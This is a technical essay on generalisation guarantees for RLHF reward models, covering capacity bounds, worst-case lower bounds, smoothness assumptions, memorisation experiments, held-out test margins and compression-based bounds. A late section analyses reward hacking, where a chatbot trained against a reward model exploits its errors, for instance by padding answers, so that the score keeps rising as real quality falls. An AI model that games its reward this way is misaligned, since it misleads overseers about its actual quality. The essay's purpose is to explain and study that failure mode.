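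An ensemble is a much smaller set than the one in the theorems. Its members are trained on nearly the same data, so they tend to agree where the data are informative, and their disagreement can show where the policy should be more conservative. With the theoretical slack, the corresponding disagreement would be the largest between any two reward functions in the class. In a rich class that is r_max for every pair of answers, so subtracting it would lower every policy's score equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The ensemble avoids this by leaving out most of the reward functions in the theorem's set, but the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies.

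## Worst-case lower bounds, and guarantees that assume a smooth reward

A short argument shows that no proof could give an error bound much below 510 if the guarantee must hold for every data distribution. This needs a separate argument because the capacity bounds computed so far are upper bounds, so the 510 might only reflect a weak proof.

### Random labels on a shattered set

Suppose a class of yes/no functions shatters a set of d inputs. A coin toss fixes each input's correct label in advance, and every example is drawn uniformly at random from the set. However the coins land, some function in the class has a true error of zero.

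A learner sees n examples, which cover at most n of the d inputs. The labels of the other inputs are independent of everything the learner has seen, so it gets each of them wrong with probability 1/2. Its expected true error is therefore at least

½ · (d − n)/d = ½ · (1 − n/d).

If d is twice n, this is 1/4. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) work through this case. If d is ten times n, it is 0.45. These are averages over the coin tosses, and the worst labelling is at least as bad as the average. So for every learner there is a fixed labelling that the class can fit perfectly but on which the learner does at least this badly.

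The theorem holds however the learner works. *High-arity PAC learning via exchangeability* (2024) proves a version in which the learner may even return a function from outside the class. Since an error rate never exceeds 1, an average error of 1/4 also implies an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook states the theorem in nearly this form, and Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof.

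The argument also applies to comparisons. If a class of scores can put 2k answers above or below zero in every pattern, we can group the answers into k pairs, and the class can order each pair either way. The digit-storing ReLU network from the reference-case calculations shatters 8 × 10^11 inputs, or 4 × 10^11 pairs. A dataset of 170,000 comparisons covers fewer than one in two million of these pairs, so the expected error is within a millionth of one half.

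The same problem limits bounds on the gap between training error and true error. For any sample, the class contains a function that gets every input in the sample right and every other input in the shattered set wrong, so its gap is at least 1 − n/d. A bound that covers all functions in the class and all distributions must be at least this large.

Higher accuracy requires even more data. Suppose a fraction 4ε of the examples is spread evenly over d rare inputs and the rest are copies of one easy input. A learner that has seen fewer than half of the rare inputs has an expected error of at least 4ε × ½ × ½ = ε. Only about 4εn of n examples are rare, so the learner needs at least about d/(8ε) examples to see half of the rare inputs. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every learner needs on the order of d/ε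 examples. The upper bound in *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that d·log(1/ε)/ε examples are enough, up to a constant and a term for the failure probability. The two bounds differ only by a factor of log(1/ε).

The argument so far assumes that some function in the class makes no errors. Annotators disagree, so no reward model can predict every choice. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that learners then need far more examples to reach the same accuracy. The worst-case excess error is of order √(d/n), which has the same form as the upper bound √(capacity / n).

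So when the capacity is far above the number of comparisons, no distribution-free guarantee that training will succeed is possible. Testing a finished model on held-out pairs is still possible, because it evaluates one fixed model and doesn't require predicting whether training will succeed.

### What survives with 16-bit weights

The digit-storing network needs weights with 105 binary digits. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that any network that stores many more labels than it has parameters needs such precision. This follows from the upper bound of bW on the VC-dimension, which comes from counting the distinct models that W weights of b bits each can represent.

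A ReLU network can nearly reach that limit. In the construction by Bartlett and colleagues, a 23-layer network reads 16-digit weights four digits at a time. All but 1,066 of its parameters are stored weights, so with 8 billion parameters it shatters almost bW = 1.28 × 10^11 inputs.

That figure assumes a format in which 16 bits hold 16 binary digits. Language models often use bfloat16, which uses eight of its bits for the exponent. It can represent every multiple of 1/256 between 0 and 1 exactly, so each weight can hold eight labels. The network then needs only 13 layers and 534 other parameters, and it shatters about 6.4 × 10^10 inputs, or 3.2 × 10^10 pairs. That is still about 190,000 pairs for every comparison in the reference case.

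The hard-attention construction by Yang and colleagues also partly works at limited precision. A weight with 16 binary digits can store one position in a table of 4,096, which gives 11 labels instead of 352. In both constructions, limited precision removes the factor of depth but leaves a lower bound proportional to the number of parameters.

### Artificial inputs and arbitrary labels

These inputs look nothing like text, since each one in the ReLU construction is a list of about 8 billion numbers.

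Memorisation theorems partly answer this, because they cover any inputs that are far enough apart, not just one specially designed set. Vardi and colleagues show that a ReLU network with B-bit weights can store arbitrary labels for any N such inputs with about N/B parameters, up to logarithmic factors, as long as B is at most √N. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) shows that about √N parameters are enough for a transformer to store labels for N sequences, almost regardless of their length. The result requires any two token vectors to be either identical or at least some minimum distance apart, which text satisfies because a vocabulary is finite.

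These networks are still unusual. The one with B-bit weights has constant width and about N/B layers. The transformer has about √N layers and stores N labels in √N parameters, so each parameter needs about √N bits.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) studies a setup closer to an ordinary model, with randomly embedded items and a single square weight matrix. It proves that the matrix can store an arbitrary label for as many items as it has weights, up to logarithmic factors. The number of bits per weight grows only logarithmically with the matrix's width. At a width of 4,096, the proof allows up to about 40 bits per weight, though its rounding is generous. A matrix of that width has 16.8 million weights, and a large language model has hundreds of matrices at least that big.

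The lower bound needs only a small fraction of the full capacity. A class that can order 1.7 million pairs in every possible way forces an expected error of 0.45 with 170,000 comparisons, and 1.7 million is 0.02% of the reference case's 8 billion parameters. Nobody has proved that Llama's architecture can order that many pairs in every possible way, but it would be surprising if a model of this size could not.

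The weak point of worst-case lower bounds is how they treat labels, because people's preferences are not random. Someone who prefers a correct answer to a wrong one will usually still prefer it after a small change of wording. A useful guarantee has to assume some regularity of this kind.

### Assuming that the true reward is smooth

Luo and colleagues assume that similar prompts have similar rewards. They treat each prompt as a point with d coordinates between 0 and 1, where d is now the input dimension, and every prompt has the same finite list of K possible answers. For each answer, the true reward is a smooth function of the prompt, with degree of smoothness β. Roughly, β = 1 means the slope is bounded, and β = 2 means the slope also changes at a bounded rate.

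The learner fits a ReLU network by maximum likelihood, then picks the highest-scoring answer for each prompt. Its regret is the average true reward it loses compared with always picking the best answer.

Two errors contribute to the regret. The stochastic error comes from having a finite sample. Luo and colleagues bound it by covering the weights with a grid, which again gives parameters times depth. In the notation used here (they write W for the width), it is of order

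√(K·L·W / n),

up to logarithms. For the reference case with K = 2, this is about 1,700, while the log-likelihood of a single comparison varies by only about 5. Assuming a smooth reward therefore does nothing for an 8-billion-parameter network directly. It helps only if a much smaller network can represent the reward well enough.

The approximation error is the loss from using the best network of a given size in place of the true reward. It is of order

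(width × depth)^(−2β/d),

again up to logarithms. A larger network lowers this error but raises the stochastic one.

Luo and colleagues keep the width fixed and choose the depth to balance the two. At fixed width, W is proportional to L, so the stochastic error grows as L/√n and the approximation error falls as L^(−2β/d). They are equal when L is of order n^(d/(2d+4β)), which is close to √n if d is much larger than β. Both errors are then of order

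n^(−β/(d+2β)).

This bounds the log-likelihood lost per comparison. Turning it into a bound on the scores requires a coverage assumption, because a model can predict the recorded choices well and still misjudge an answer that rarely appears in them. The network of compared answers, with each link weighted by how often annotators compared that pair, has to be well connected. Luo and colleagues give an example with four answers, in which annotators compare the first with the second and the second with the third many times, but the third with the fourth only once. The fourth answer's score then depends on a single choice however large the dataset is, so the squared error of the scores may not shrink at all as n grows.

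The last step, from scores to regret, depends on how clear people's preferences are. The margin condition limits the share of prompts on which the best answer beats another with a probability between ½ and ½ + t. This share must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α is between 0 and 1 and a larger α means clearer preferences. For example, if the best answer's chance of winning is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, α = ½ and the chance is below 55% on 10% of prompts.

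To see why this helps, let E be the average squared error of the scores and split the prompts by the gap η between the best reward and the second best:

1. Where the gap is at most η, only choosing between near-equal answers is a cheap mistake, and the margin condition makes such prompts rare. Their contribution is of order η × η^(α/(1−α)) = η^(1/(1−α)).
2. Where the gap is larger, the learner picks a wrong answer only if its scores are off by more than η in total. By Markov's inequality this happens on a fraction of prompts of order at most E/η².
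3. Choosing η to balance the two contributions gives a regret of order E^(1/(3−2α)).

Combining this with the bound on the scores gives the final rate,

regret of order n^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α))), up to logarithms.

The exponent is three times as large when preferences are perfectly clear as it is without a margin condition. Clear preferences can therefore improve the rate, but the rate still depends on the input dimension.

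### The curse of dimension

Whether the rate is useful depends on the dimension d. The table gives n^(−β/(d+2β)) for n = 170,000 and β = 1, and the increase in data needed to halve it. A value near 1 means the data have barely reduced the bound.

| Input dimension d | Rate at n = 170,000 | Increase in data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 8 times |
| 5 | 0.18 | 128 times |
| 20 | 0.58 | 4.2 million times |
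| 100 | 0.89 | 5 × 10^30 times |
| 4,096 | 0.997 | 4 × 10^1,233 times |

In the reference case, one hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. The full input contains one such vector for each of 4,096 tokens, so it has 16.8 million dimensions.

The coin-toss argument also explains this slow rate. There are 3^d prompts whose coordinates are all 0, ½ or 1, and any two are at least ½ apart. If the score gap between two answers can change by up to 2 per unit of distance, it can be +½ or −½ at these prompts in any pattern, so the class of such smooth rewards shatters all 3^d. In 11 dimensions that is 177,147 prompts, which is more than the number of comparisons, and in 20 dimensions it is 3.5 billion.

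The table also leaves out the constants, which are large. For β = 1, d = 20, two answers and score gaps of up to 5, the theorem bounds the squared error of the scores by about 800 million, even with the unspecified constant set to 1, while scores between 0 and 5 cannot have a squared error above 50. Although its size grows only as √n, the network in the theorem would have a width of 182,400 and some 220,000 layers, or about 7 × 10^15 parameters.

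Assuming a smoother reward improves the rate. With d = 4,096 and β = 2,048, the rate would be n^(−1/4), or about 0.05. But the bound also contains the factor d^(β+1), which would then be 4,096^2,049.

The finite list of answers is at least as hard to reconcile with language models. The bound grows with √K, and its divisor includes the measure of how well comparisons connect the answers, which is at most 2/(K − 1). A chatbot can write an astronomical number of answers, most of which never appear in any dataset. Many are near-copies of each other, so the best answer and the runner-up will often be almost equally good, which pushes α towards zero.

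### Does text have a low intrinsic dimension?

The usual reply to the curse of dimension is that real data fill only a small part of the space. One coordinate is enough to locate a point on a curve in three-dimensional space, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. If texts lie near a smooth surface, or manifold, of dimension 20, perhaps the rate should use 20 instead of 4,096.

We can't simply put the smaller number into the theorem of Luo and colleagues, which assumes that prompts have a probability density over the whole d-dimensional cube. Points on a thin surface do not. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, prove a result that does allow this. For inputs on a manifold of dimension d inside a space of dimension D, a suitably chosen transformer has an expected squared error of order

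D·d²·n^(−2β/(2β+d)),

up to logarithms, for β at most 1. The large dimension D is now only a multiplier. With β = 1, d = 20 and n = 170,000, the power of n is about 0.33, although D·d² is 1.6 million for D = 4,096. The theorem is also about regression with exact values: each training example gives the true function's value, whereas a comparison gives only one noisy choice.

Havrilla and Liao tested the exponent on language models. They trained models with 125 million parameters on varying amounts of web text, database code and simple children's stories. They estimated the intrinsic dimension d from the distances between neighbouring token vectors in the final layer, and most of their estimates were between about 13 and 20. With β = 1, the theory predicts that the loss falls as n^(−2/(2+d)). The observed exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions.

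I find the agreement encouraging, but it doesn't show that the assumptions hold for reward models. Havrilla and Liao could not measure the dimension of text directly. A trained network produces the final-layer vectors after learning to compress text, whereas the theorem requires the inputs themselves to lie on a manifold. They also assumed β = 1 without measuring it, and a reward may change abruptly where the text barely changes, as when someone adds the word "not" to medical advice. Finally, they measured how well models predict the next token, which may not improve with data at the same rate as predictions of preferences.

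There is also some evidence against the manifold assumption. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the input embeddings of four models, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Near a point on a smooth surface of dimension k, the number of neighbours within distance r should grow roughly as r^k, so a log-log plot of that number against r should be roughly a straight line with slope k. They looked for tokens where the slope changes significantly and found some in all four models, so the embeddings either do not form a manifold or curve very sharply.

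This does not contradict the estimates by Havrilla and Liao, since input embeddings and final-layer vectors are different objects. But Robinson and colleagues also prove that longer contexts do not permanently remove the irregularities, and they give conditions under which the irregularities carry over to a model's output. A single number for the dimension of text may leave out a lot of variation.

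### A simulation with networks of many sizes

Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the true reward is smooth by design. Each prompt consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and has two possible answers. One answer's reward is a sine function of a weighted sum of the transformed inputs, and the other's is the negative of that. The simulated annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model or a similar model based on the normal distribution.

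The networks have widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. Luo and colleagues report sizes from 64 to about 20 million parameters, although a fully connected network with the greatest width and depth would have closer to 200 million. They trained each network on 16,384 (2^14) comparisons, used half as many for evaluation, measured regret on a further 16,384, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

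Regret fell as the networks became wider and deeper, stayed nearly flat over a broad range of sizes, then rose for the largest networks. Two other reward functions gave the same pattern. In a separate experiment with a network of width 64 and depth 4, making 10% to 80% of the training preferences nearly 50/50 raised regret and made it vary more between runs.

The flat region is hard to predict from the stochastic error bound. With two answers and 16,384 comparisons, √(K·L·W/n) is below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 2,700 parameters, and it reaches about 180 for 20 million parameters and 13 layers. Regret did not grow nearly as fast. This doesn't contradict the formula, which is only an upper bound, but it suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to a trained network's error when the reward is smooth.

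Luo and colleagues attribute the eventual rise to stochastic error. The difficulty of training very deep, plain ReLU networks could also explain it, and the simulation does not separate the two explanations. The simulation also does not test the networks in the theorem, which for this problem would have a width of 45,600 and about 43,000 layers.

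## Experiments and held-out tests of reward models

Capacity bounds have to allow for networks that memorise their training labels and learn nothing else. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image classifiers can do this. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, with a random one. A network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy and scored 9.8% on test images, about chance. When trained on the true labels, the network also reached 100% training accuracy but scored 86% on the test images.

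The gap between training error and test error was therefore 14 points in one case and 90 in the other, although the network and the number of images were the same. A distribution-free bound on this gap has to cover both cases, so it can't be lower than about 90 points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from this that these networks generalise well even though their class of functions is not simple.

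Fitting random labels also gives a lower bound on the VC-dimension. If a class can produce at least half of the possible labellings of n inputs, a form of Sauer's lemma implies that it shatters some subset of n/2 of them. A reward model that could fit random preferences on 170,000 pairs at least half the time would have a VC-dimension of at least 85,000, and √(capacity / n) would be at least 0.7.

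### Bits per parameter and bits per label

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a language model can store. They generated random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They trained small GPT-style models from scratch on these sequences and calculated how many fewer bits each sequence takes to encode with the trained model. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so practically all of the saving comes from memorisation.

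As the datasets grew, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit precision raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. These are lower bounds, since a model trained with a better method might store more.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 2.9 × 10^10 bits. A comparison's label carries at most one bit, and less if it is partly predictable (0.84 bits if 73% of people prefer the same answer). The reference case therefore has about 170,000 bits of storage for every comparison, and about 47,000 parameters could hold all the labels. Even if 3.6 bits were a true upper limit, replacing 16 with it would only lower the bound on the error gap from 510 to about 240.

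Other measurements are lower but lead to the same conclusion. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment, which would still leave 37,000 bits per comparison. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained model and trains only small added matrices. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the adapter stored at least 2 bits per adapter parameter.

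Storing this much takes many passes over the data. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences, so even with a dataset of 4 million sequences, the model trained on each one about 500 times. Developers often train a reward model on each comparison only once.

### Reward models trained on random or flipped preferences

The closest equivalent of the random-label experiment for reward models gave a different result. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators record which answer they prefer and how strongly, on a seven-level scale. They replaced between 25% and 100% of the labels with random levels, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for five epochs (passes over the data), and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

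| Share of random labels | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Training on only random labels barely improved the model's accuracy on the training data either. Unlike the image classifiers, this much larger model did not memorise its random labels.

A lack of capacity cannot be the reason. The random labels for the 8,677 training examples contain about 24,000 bits, roughly a millionth of what the model could store at 3.6 bits per parameter. Five epochs of gentle fine-tuning are a more likely explanation, although Afsharrad and colleagues did not test longer training. If so, a short training run reaches far fewer functions than the class contains, and a bound based on the whole class does not account for this.

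*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward model accuracy stayed about the same until 30% to 40% of the training labels were flipped. Random flips can weaken a majority preference without reversing it. If 90% of people prefer answer 1 and 30% of the labels are flipped at random, answer 1 still wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time, so a model that learns general patterns can recover the majority preference. Noise still does harm when data are limited, as the simulation by Luo and colleagues showed.

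Reward models memorise real preferences if they are trained for long enough. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and Community with 137,000. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five, so the researchers could compare how well models predicted a pair with and without training on it.

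Most pairs were easier for the model to predict after it had trained on them. In a few ten-epoch runs, the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch. Verhoeven and colleagues infer from this that the model had memorised the whole dataset. They used LoRA and trained only 22.5 million parameters, but at 2 bits each, these could still store nearly 800 bits per PRISM pair.

The models learned that people tend to prefer longer answers and answers that comply with the request, and applied this to new pairs. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as pairs where the person chose a very short answer or a refusal.

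### Accuracy by model size, data and number of epochs

The √(capacity / n) formula suggests that larger models generalise worse. With a fixed dataset and 16-bit weights, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters multiplies the bound on the error gap by 3.7.

Measured accuracy rises with model size, even though parameter-counting bounds loosen. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on the same 26 million preference pairs. The table gives the models' average scores on seven benchmarks and their scores on one of these, RewardBench 2. This harder successor to RewardBench requires the model to pick the best of several answers.

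| Pretrained model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 | 84.1 |

This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits how large the gap can be. It doesn't show that extra parameters help by themselves, because larger models also gain better knowledge of language and facts from pretraining. The two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 6.5 points on average, more than the difference between the 1.7-billion and 8-billion Qwen models.

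An older result points the same way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula to the held-out accuracy of reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(W / 10^11) + 0.015·log(n / 80,000).

Reward model accuracy rises with both parameter count and data, and ten times more data helps about twice as much as ten times more parameters. The formula fits only roughly, and a second dataset did not follow it.

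In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs drawn from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same site rose with both model size and the amount of data. They made a single pass over the data, so the loss on each batch was computed before the model had trained on it. The training loss therefore also measured performance on new data, and it kept falling.

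Results on other kinds of comparison were mixed. All model sizes got better at spotting answers with planted errors. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily with more data, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help at any size. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, because larger models trained on more data relied less on length and formatting, while some of the test annotators favoured long answers.

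Data quality also matters, although the theorems account only for the number of comparisons. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million pairs without checking the labels, the resulting model was no better than their initial one. In an early training run, a model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Repeating data is riskier than adding parameters. While building InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI found that its reward model overfitted in a single pass if the same answer appeared in several separately shuffled pairs. OpenAI solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on one of its models, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model was trained on the same data a second time.

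Verhoeven and colleagues measured a milder decline. Between the first and third epochs, held-out accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. The decline may have been milder because they used LoRA, which led to less memorisation than full fine-tuning in several studies they cite. They also repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model instead of a 1-billion-parameter one. The larger model memorised slightly more, but its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. So the gap between training and held-out accuracy can grow with model size without the model getting worse on new data.

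Even the largest gaps are far smaller than the bounds. In another experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues on HelpSteer2, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted the exact preference level for 60.2% of training examples and 29.7% of test examples after five epochs. This gap of 0.305 shows severe overfitting, but counting stored models gives a bound of about 2,300 for the same case.

### What 8,500 held-out comparisons can guarantee

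Developers can get a much better guarantee by keeping some comparisons out of training. Suppose they have finished training a model and then test it on m new pairs, drawn independently from the same source as the training data. Let p be the model's true error, and let X_i be 1 if it fails to give the preferred answer in pair i the higher score and 0 otherwise. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, define error in the same way. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of the X_i can be from p:

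1. Choose any λ > 0. The average exceeds p by at least t only if e^(λ·Σ(X_i − p)) is at least e^(λmt). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of the first expression divided by the second.
2. Because the pairs are independent, that expected value is a product of m factors, one per pair. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8). To see this, take the logarithm of a factor as a function of λ. It starts at 0 with slope 0, and its second derivative is the variance of a variable confined to an interval of length 1, which never exceeds 1/4.
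3. The probability is therefore at most e^(mλ²/8 − λmt). The best choice is λ = 4t, which gives e^(−2mt²).

The same limit holds for an average that is too low, so the two together have a probability of at most 2e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ gives

t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

For m = 8,500 held-out pairs and δ = 0.05, t is √(3.69 / 17,000), or 0.0147. If the model gets 28% of these pairs wrong, its true error is between 26.5% and 29.5% with 95% confidence. The test uses only 5% of the reference case's 170,000 comparisons.

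The held-out margin does not depend on the number of parameters. The bound of 510 came from the same inequality, but it had to hold for all N functions in the class at once. Here N is 1, because the developers fixed the model before looking at the test pairs. If they test several models and keep the best, N is the number they tested, and the margin grows to 1.8 points for five models and 2.5 points for a thousand. Compression bounds, which avoid setting data aside, should be compared with these margins.

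The pairs have to be independent. If 8,500 comparisons come from 1,700 prompts with five comparisons each, the safe approach is to treat each prompt's average as a single draw, which widens the margin to 3.3 points. Splitting the data by person matters for the same reason. Verhoeven and colleagues did this to keep one user's preferences from appearing in both training and test data.

A held-out test cannot replace a confidence set, because it measures how often one model agrees with annotators, while pessimistic planning needs a set that contains the true reward function. Many very different reward functions could have an error of 28%, and the test does not rule them out. Testing the five members of an ensemble is easy, but it does not show that any of them is close to the true reward.

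The error rate also doesn't measure how large the mistakes are. Afsharrad and colleagues found that when a standard Bradley–Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the rejected answer scored 3.8 higher than the chosen one on average, and in some cases about 20 higher. Training a chatbot to maximise the score will push it towards answers that are overrated in this way.

### Why optimisation can defeat an accurate reward model

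Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the change of distribution that comes from training a chatbot against the reward model from sampling error, which comes from having a finite number of prompts and answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, they show that the error in a policy's average reward is at most

C × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution).

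Here C is the square root of the average of (probability under the policy / probability in the training data)² over the training distribution. It has the same role as the coverage factor in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee.

Suppose a reward model is perfect except on one odd kind of answer, which makes up 0.1% of the data and which it scores as 1 when the true reward is 0. The root-mean-square error is √0.001, or 0.032. About 17 of 8,500 test pairs would contain such an answer, so even if the model got all of them wrong, the error rate would rise by just 0.2 percentage points.

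Now suppose the chatbot learns in training to give these answers half the time. The reward model then overestimates the chatbot's average reward by 0.5. C is about 15.8, and 15.8 × 0.032 is about 0.5, so the bound is almost exact. More data from the original distribution would give a more precise estimate of the 0.032, but neither that nor a smaller capacity term would change C.

Real reward models have weaknesses of this kind. Favouring longer answers is a plausible example, since a model that has learned to do this may do well on ordinary pairs but badly once a chatbot pads everything it writes.

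*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found a case in which testing on the original distribution would have favoured the wrong model. A reward model learned from preferences with labelling errors was closer to the true reward than one learned from clean preferences when both were compared on the distribution used for reward learning, but further from it on the situations that the policy reached through reinforcement learning. Larger reward models may also lead to a bigger change of distribution, so size can matter in a way that the capacity bounds do not measure.

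The reward typically keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. Gao and colleagues established this for learned reward models in 2023, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it again in training that scores answers against written criteria. In a medical experiment, the training score and a separate reference score at first rose together. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, and by step 600 the model was worse than it had been at the peak. The training score kept rising after the peak, to 72%.

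Developers can repeat the held-out test on the new chatbot by asking people to compare a fresh sample of its answers. With 8,500 independent comparisons the margin is again 1.5 points, but the result applies only to that version of the chatbot, because further training changes the distribution of answers again.

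## Bounds computed from the trained weights

Every capacity bound so far depends on all the functions that an architecture can compute, including those that training would never produce. A bound can instead depend only on the model that training did produce. Such a bound is small if the trained model is simple by a measure chosen before seeing the data. Researchers have mainly measured simplicity by the size of the weights or the number of bits needed to write the model down.

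### Norms of the weights

Norm-based bounds replace the number of parameters with limits on how much each layer can magnify its input. For transformers, Edelman and colleagues (2022) proved a bound on the gap between training and true error of roughly the form

(product of the layers' norm factors) / √n,

with the context length T appearing only in a logarithm. Trauger and Tewari (2024) removed the dependence on T altogether. The number of parameters does not appear directly in either bound, so a huge network with small weights could in principle have a good guarantee.

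The product of the norms makes the bound large because the norms enter it directly, whereas they enter the covering bounds through a logarithm. If each of 32 layers contributes a factor of 2, the product is about 4 billion, and dividing by √170,000 ≈ 412 leaves about 10 million. For the reference case, the expression falls below 1 only if the average factor per layer is below about 1.2, even with all other constants set to 1.

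A norm limit normally has to be fixed before training. To use the norms of the finished model, one can prove the bound for a list of limits, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and divide the permitted failure probability among them. This adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound, but it doesn't reduce the norms. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that the large spectral norms of practical networks often make norm-based bounds vacuous. They and several other groups have had more success with bounds based on description length.

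### Description length

Suppose we fix a code before looking at the data, meaning a rule that turns strings of bits into models. No valid string may be the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all valid strings is then at most 1. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Give a model with a C-bit description a failure probability of δ·2^(−C).
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of one fixed model exceeds its training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ·2^(−C) gives t = √((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).
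3. The failure probabilities of all the models add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound therefore holds for every model at once, including the one that training finds.

Leaving out the small term for δ, the gap is at most

√(C·ln 2 / (2n)).

If every model's description has the same length, the bound reduces to counting stored models, and C = 1.28 × 10^11 gives 510 as before. Giving some models much shorter descriptions than others can tighten the bound. Only a few models can have short descriptions, so the bound is useful only if training ends at one of them.

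For 170,000 comparisons and a gap of 0.1, C can be at most

2 × 170,000 × 0.1² / ln 2 ≈ 4,900 bits.

This is about 600 bytes, or 300 weights of 16 bits each. A gap of 0.05 allows only about 1,200 bits. Eight billion weights won't fit in 600 bytes, but a description of how fine-tuning changed them might. If the code treats the pretrained model as given, only the change counts towards C.

This is a special case of a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound uses a prior, which is a probability distribution over models that is chosen before seeing the data, and includes a penalty for how far the result of training departs from it. For a single model with prior probability 2^(−C), the penalty is C·ln 2.

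### Language models compressed during and after training

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the method to next-token prediction. They trained GPT-2-style models with 124 to 849 million parameters on web documents. Each model started from fixed random weights. Training adjusted only a short vector of numbers, which a fixed rule expanded into changes to the full network. They then rounded the numbers in the vector to a few levels and compressed the result.

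For the 124-million-parameter model, the bound on the loss was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. The bound on the share of wrong predictions was 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing among some 50,000 tokens. Both bounds are barely non-vacuous. The compression also made the model much worse. Its validation loss was 10.5 bits per token, while an ordinary model of the same size reached 4.35, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

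Part of the problem was the low number of independent examples, since each document counted as only one. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues used an inequality for dependent data that allowed them to count each token as a data point. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the model descriptions could be far longer, so they took finished LLaMA 2 models and rounded the weights to 2 bits. The bound on next-token error was 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The guarantee covers only new draws of the next token after contexts already in the dataset, not after new contexts.

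These bounds work at 70 billion parameters because language modelling has so much data. At 2 bits per weight, the model's weights hold about 0.12 bits per token, compared with 750,000 bits per comparison in the reference case.

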